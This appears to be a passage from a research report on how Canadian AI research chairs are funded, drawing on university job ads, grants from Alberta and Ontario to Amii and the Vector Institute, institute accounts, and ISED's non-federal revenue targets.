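The clearest evidence comes from job advertisements for professors whom Amii planned to nominate as chairs. The University of Alberta's *Tenure-Track Position in Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning/Deep Learning Theory* (2024) offers a salary under the Faculty Agreement, administrative support and access to Amii's "internal funding resources", but gives no amount for these resources. A 2025 medical imaging position at the same university had the same terms.

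The chair's "salary supplement" therefore comes on top of a regular university salary, at least in Alberta. But the advertisements do not list the budget that funds this salary, and the university may pay part of it with money from Amii.

They also do not mention start-up funds, laboratory space or reduced teaching. Candidates may be able to negotiate for these, but the university does not seem to reduce teaching routinely. The University of Alberta's *Tenure-Track Positions in Artificial Intelligence Applied to Science, Healthcare, or Society* (2024) requires new professors to teach "as expected by their home department" and build their own funded research programs.

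The job does not guarantee a chair. Amii's *Now Hiring*, a recruitment page for the same positions, offers at least five years of chair funding only "if your nomination is successful". Amii's other benefits, including a shared workspace in downtown Edmonton, do not depend on the nomination.

Universities probably do not have to match the chair award with their own money. CIFAR has to match the federal grant for its core activities, and counted $11.2 million in non-federal funding towards this in 2024–25, but its accounts include no matching condition for the AI strategy. ISED wants each institute to get half of its total revenue from non-federal sources, but this target does not require a university to contribute a set amount per chair.

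### Amii's $30 million for the University of Alberta

Amii (2023) announced $30 million on January 31, 2023, to hire 20 professors at the University of Alberta and continue its existing research program. The money was to last five years and followed $15 million that Amii had given the university in the strategy's first phase.

The University of Alberta planned to hire five of the 20 in computing science and the rest in health, energy and Indigenous leadership, according to Education News Canada's *New research chairs will help shape the evolving landscape of AI* (2023). The first recruit, privacy researcher Bailey Kacsmar, joined Amii in July 2023. By 2024 the plan had grown to 21 positions, and in May 2026 the university reported 25 hires.

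Amii's $30 million came from the federal strategy. CTV News' *$30M Amii investment into AI an 'enormous step forward' for research* (2023) reported that CIFAR would provide the money, and the University of Alberta's *U of A and Amii usher in a new wave* (2023) attributed it to the strategy's research funding, through CIFAR.

The $30 million most likely includes chair awards. Amii said that the money would also support the chairs established with the earlier $15 million. Over five years, $30 million is $6 million a year, which CIFAR's accounts show is as much as it spent on "Institution Support" in total in each of 2023–24 and 2024–25. Unless Amii received all of that and the other two institutes received none, some of the $30 million had to come from elsewhere, and the chairs program is by far the largest other part of CIFAR's strategy budget.

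The average amount each hire receives can't be reliably calculated without knowing how much of the $30 million went to existing chairs. Dividing the total by 25 hires gives $1.2 million each, but some of the money went to people already at the university, including four faculty members whose funding it extended, according to CTV News. A private donor, the Dianne and Irving Kipnes Foundation, also helped pay for two of the health positions.

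Not all 25 hires became chairs. The university wrote that "some" of them had, and Amii described successful candidates as eligible for a nomination. Education News Canada's version of the university's 2023 article refers to "20 new chairs", but the university's website has the more accurate wording, that 20 faculty members would be eligible to become chairs.

Davidson's list from May 2026 has 15 new chairs at the University of Alberta, so at least ten of the 25 hires either became chairs in another round or had not become chairs. The number could be higher, because some of the 15 may have worked at the university before the campaign.

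Amii (2026) reported a total of 71 researchers, including 32 chairs. The 32 seem to be only the Amii chairs in the May round. Csaba Szepesvari, Adam White and Rupam Mahmood, three Alberta chairs whom CIFAR interviewed in 2025, are not on the May list. Dividing Amii's funding by 32 would therefore overstate the amount per chair.

### Alberta's grants to Amii

Two months after Amii announced its $30 million for the university, the Alberta government gave Amii a separate $30 million. Taproot Edmonton's *Province invests $30M in Amii to further AI adoption* (2023) described the provincial money as a way to bring AI "out of the academy and into industry", a different purpose from the hiring campaign.

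Alberta's latest grant, announced in July 2026, is larger, at $50 million over five years. According to the Government of Alberta's *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work*, Advanced Education and the technology ministry are each contributing $15 million, the social services ministry $10 million, and the primary health care ministry and the schools and child care ministry $5 million each.

The province wants Amii to improve public services and health care, prepare people for jobs that use AI, and help companies adopt the technology. Amii's *Putting Alberta's AI Advantage to Work* (2026) adds "world-class research" to these goals, so some of the money could reach chairs. The $15 million from Advanced Education, the ministry responsible for universities, is perhaps the most likely source, although its minister spoke about preparing students for work. Neither the province nor Amii set aside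 an amount for chairs.

The new grant averages $10 million a year, more than double Alberta's earlier average. The province had invested about $100 million in Amii since 2002, or roughly $4 million a year. Most of the increase seems to be for applying AI. The province also wants to keep intellectual property created with its money in Alberta, which could matter to a chair who works with a company elsewhere.

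### Ontario's grants to the Vector Institute

Ontario announced up to $27 million for the Vector Institute in June 2023. According to the Vector Institute (2023), the money was meant to develop AI talent, speed up safe adoption of AI and make smaller Ontario companies more competitive. The figure does not cover all of Ontario's support since 2017, because the province also helped to establish the institute.

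Vector's accounts are more useful than the announcement because they show how much came from each funder in a given year. The figures below are from the Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials*, with calculated percentages:

| Source | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research money, through CIFAR | $9.1 million | 25% |
| Industry partners | $9.1 million | 25% |
| Province of Ontario | $8.1 million | 22% |
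| Federal money for helping businesses use AI | $5.0 million | 14% |
| Investment income and other revenue | $5.5 million | 15% |

Ontario funds Vector's core programs, workforce development, scholarships, AI master's programs and a health initiative. Vector lists the chairs program only under federal research funding, which is strong evidence that Ontario does not directly fund the chair awards.

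CIFAR spent only $6.0 million on institution support in 2024–25, so at least $3.1 million of Vector's $9.1 million had to come from another part of the strategy budget, almost certainly the chairs program. That would mean at least one institute was still receiving chair money in the strategy's second phase.

Student scholarships in Ontario may reduce a chair's costs. In 2025–26, the Vector Institute awarded scholarships of $17,500 each to 120 graduate students, for a total of $2.1 million (*Annual report 2025-26*). A chair who supervises one of these students may be able to pay the student less and use the federal money saved for something else. But the scholarship belongs to the student, so it isn't part of the chair's funding.

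Vector may also supplement its chairs' research budgets. It spent $12.6 million on research operations and academic partnerships in 2024–25, $3.5 million more than it received from CIFAR. The difference could have funded a supplement, but it could just as easily have paid for staff, events or researchers who are not chairs. Only 41 of Vector's 57 faculty members were chairs in 2025–26, and it also supports a much larger group of affiliated researchers.

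Vector's contribution to computing is more definite. It spent $5.4 million on the federal computing project for AI researchers in 2024–25 and listed no specific grant for it among its revenue. The institute ran a $5.9 million deficit that year, which it could cover from its reserves, so it probably paid for at least part of the computing from those reserves. The new system benefits chairs as well as other researchers across Canada.

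### Quebec, Mila and the non-federal shares

In its second-phase evaluation, ISED compared how much of each organisation's revenue came from outside the federal government:

| Organisation | Non-federal share | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Amii | 47% | 50% |
| Mila | 53% | 50% |
| Vector Institute | 52% | 50% |
| CIFAR | 30% | none given |

These figures cover whole organisations, and for the institutes they include money from companies and fees for services as well as provincial grants. They do not mean that the provinces pay for about half of each chair.

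ISED put Vector's non-federal share at 52%, but Ontario supplied only 22% of Vector's revenue in 2024–25, slightly less than companies did. Because the federal money for chairs comes separately, the 22% does not measure Ontario's share of a chair's funding.

ISED's 53% figure for Mila combines Quebec's grants with industry money and fees, so the province's share could be higher or lower than Vector's 22%. Mila's audited accounts would be the best place to find the provincial amount, and Quebec's grant agreements should show what it is for. Even a large grant would not establish that Quebec supplements the chairs' awards, because the province could be paying for Mila's building, staff or work with companies.

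The provinces contribute very little to CIFAR. Alberta agreed to give it $2.1 million over three years from March 2024, and Quebec $2.4 million over four years from March 2021. Together, these contributions came to $1.0 million in 2024–25, less than 2% of CIFAR's revenue. Most of CIFAR's non-federal money came from foundations, companies, individuals and research organisations.

CIFAR does not specify in its accounts what the provincial money pays for, except that Alberta restricts its contribution to certain programs and expenses. Some of the provincial money might go to the AI strategy, but it cannot add much to the chairs. In 2024–25, only about $630,000 of CIFAR's spending on the strategy came from sources other than the federal strategy money. If all of it had come from the provinces and gone to chairs, it would have been less than $5,000 per chair.

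### Chairs outside their institute's province

Nine of the 42 chairs in the May 2026 round work outside their institute's province:

| Institute | University | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Amii | University of British Columbia | 4 |
| Amii | Simon Fraser University, British Columbia | 2 |
| Amii | University of Regina, Saskatchewan | 1 |
| Amii | Carleton University, Ontario | 1 |
| Vector Institute | University of British Columbia | 1 |

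This makes it risky to infer provincial funding from the institute's name. For example, CTV News (2026) reported that most of the $24 million would go to people in Edmonton. That is probably true, because 24 of the 42 chairs are at the University of Alberta, but the eight other Amii chairs work elsewhere.

It is unclear whether anyone tops up the funding of these nine chairs. They can receive the federal award wherever they work in Canada, and their universities presumably pay their salaries. But Amii's $30 million was for the University of Alberta, so an Amii chair in Vancouver would not benefit from it directly. Amii advertised its internal research funding to people applying for jobs in Edmonton, and may or may not offer the same support to its chairs at other universities.

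Chairs who move to another province are even less likely to keep their provincial funding, because Alberta and Ontario fund their institutes largely to help their own residents and companies. British Columbia and Saskatchewan have no national AI institute to fund, although either province could support a chair through the chair's university.

Some researchers have connections to two institutes. Yuhong Guo, the Amii chair at Carleton, is also a Vector faculty affiliate and might be able to get help from both. For most of the nine, though, any supplement probably depends on what they can negotiate with their own university. An Amii chair in Edmonton may therefore have considerably more support than one in Vancouver, even if their federal awards are equal.
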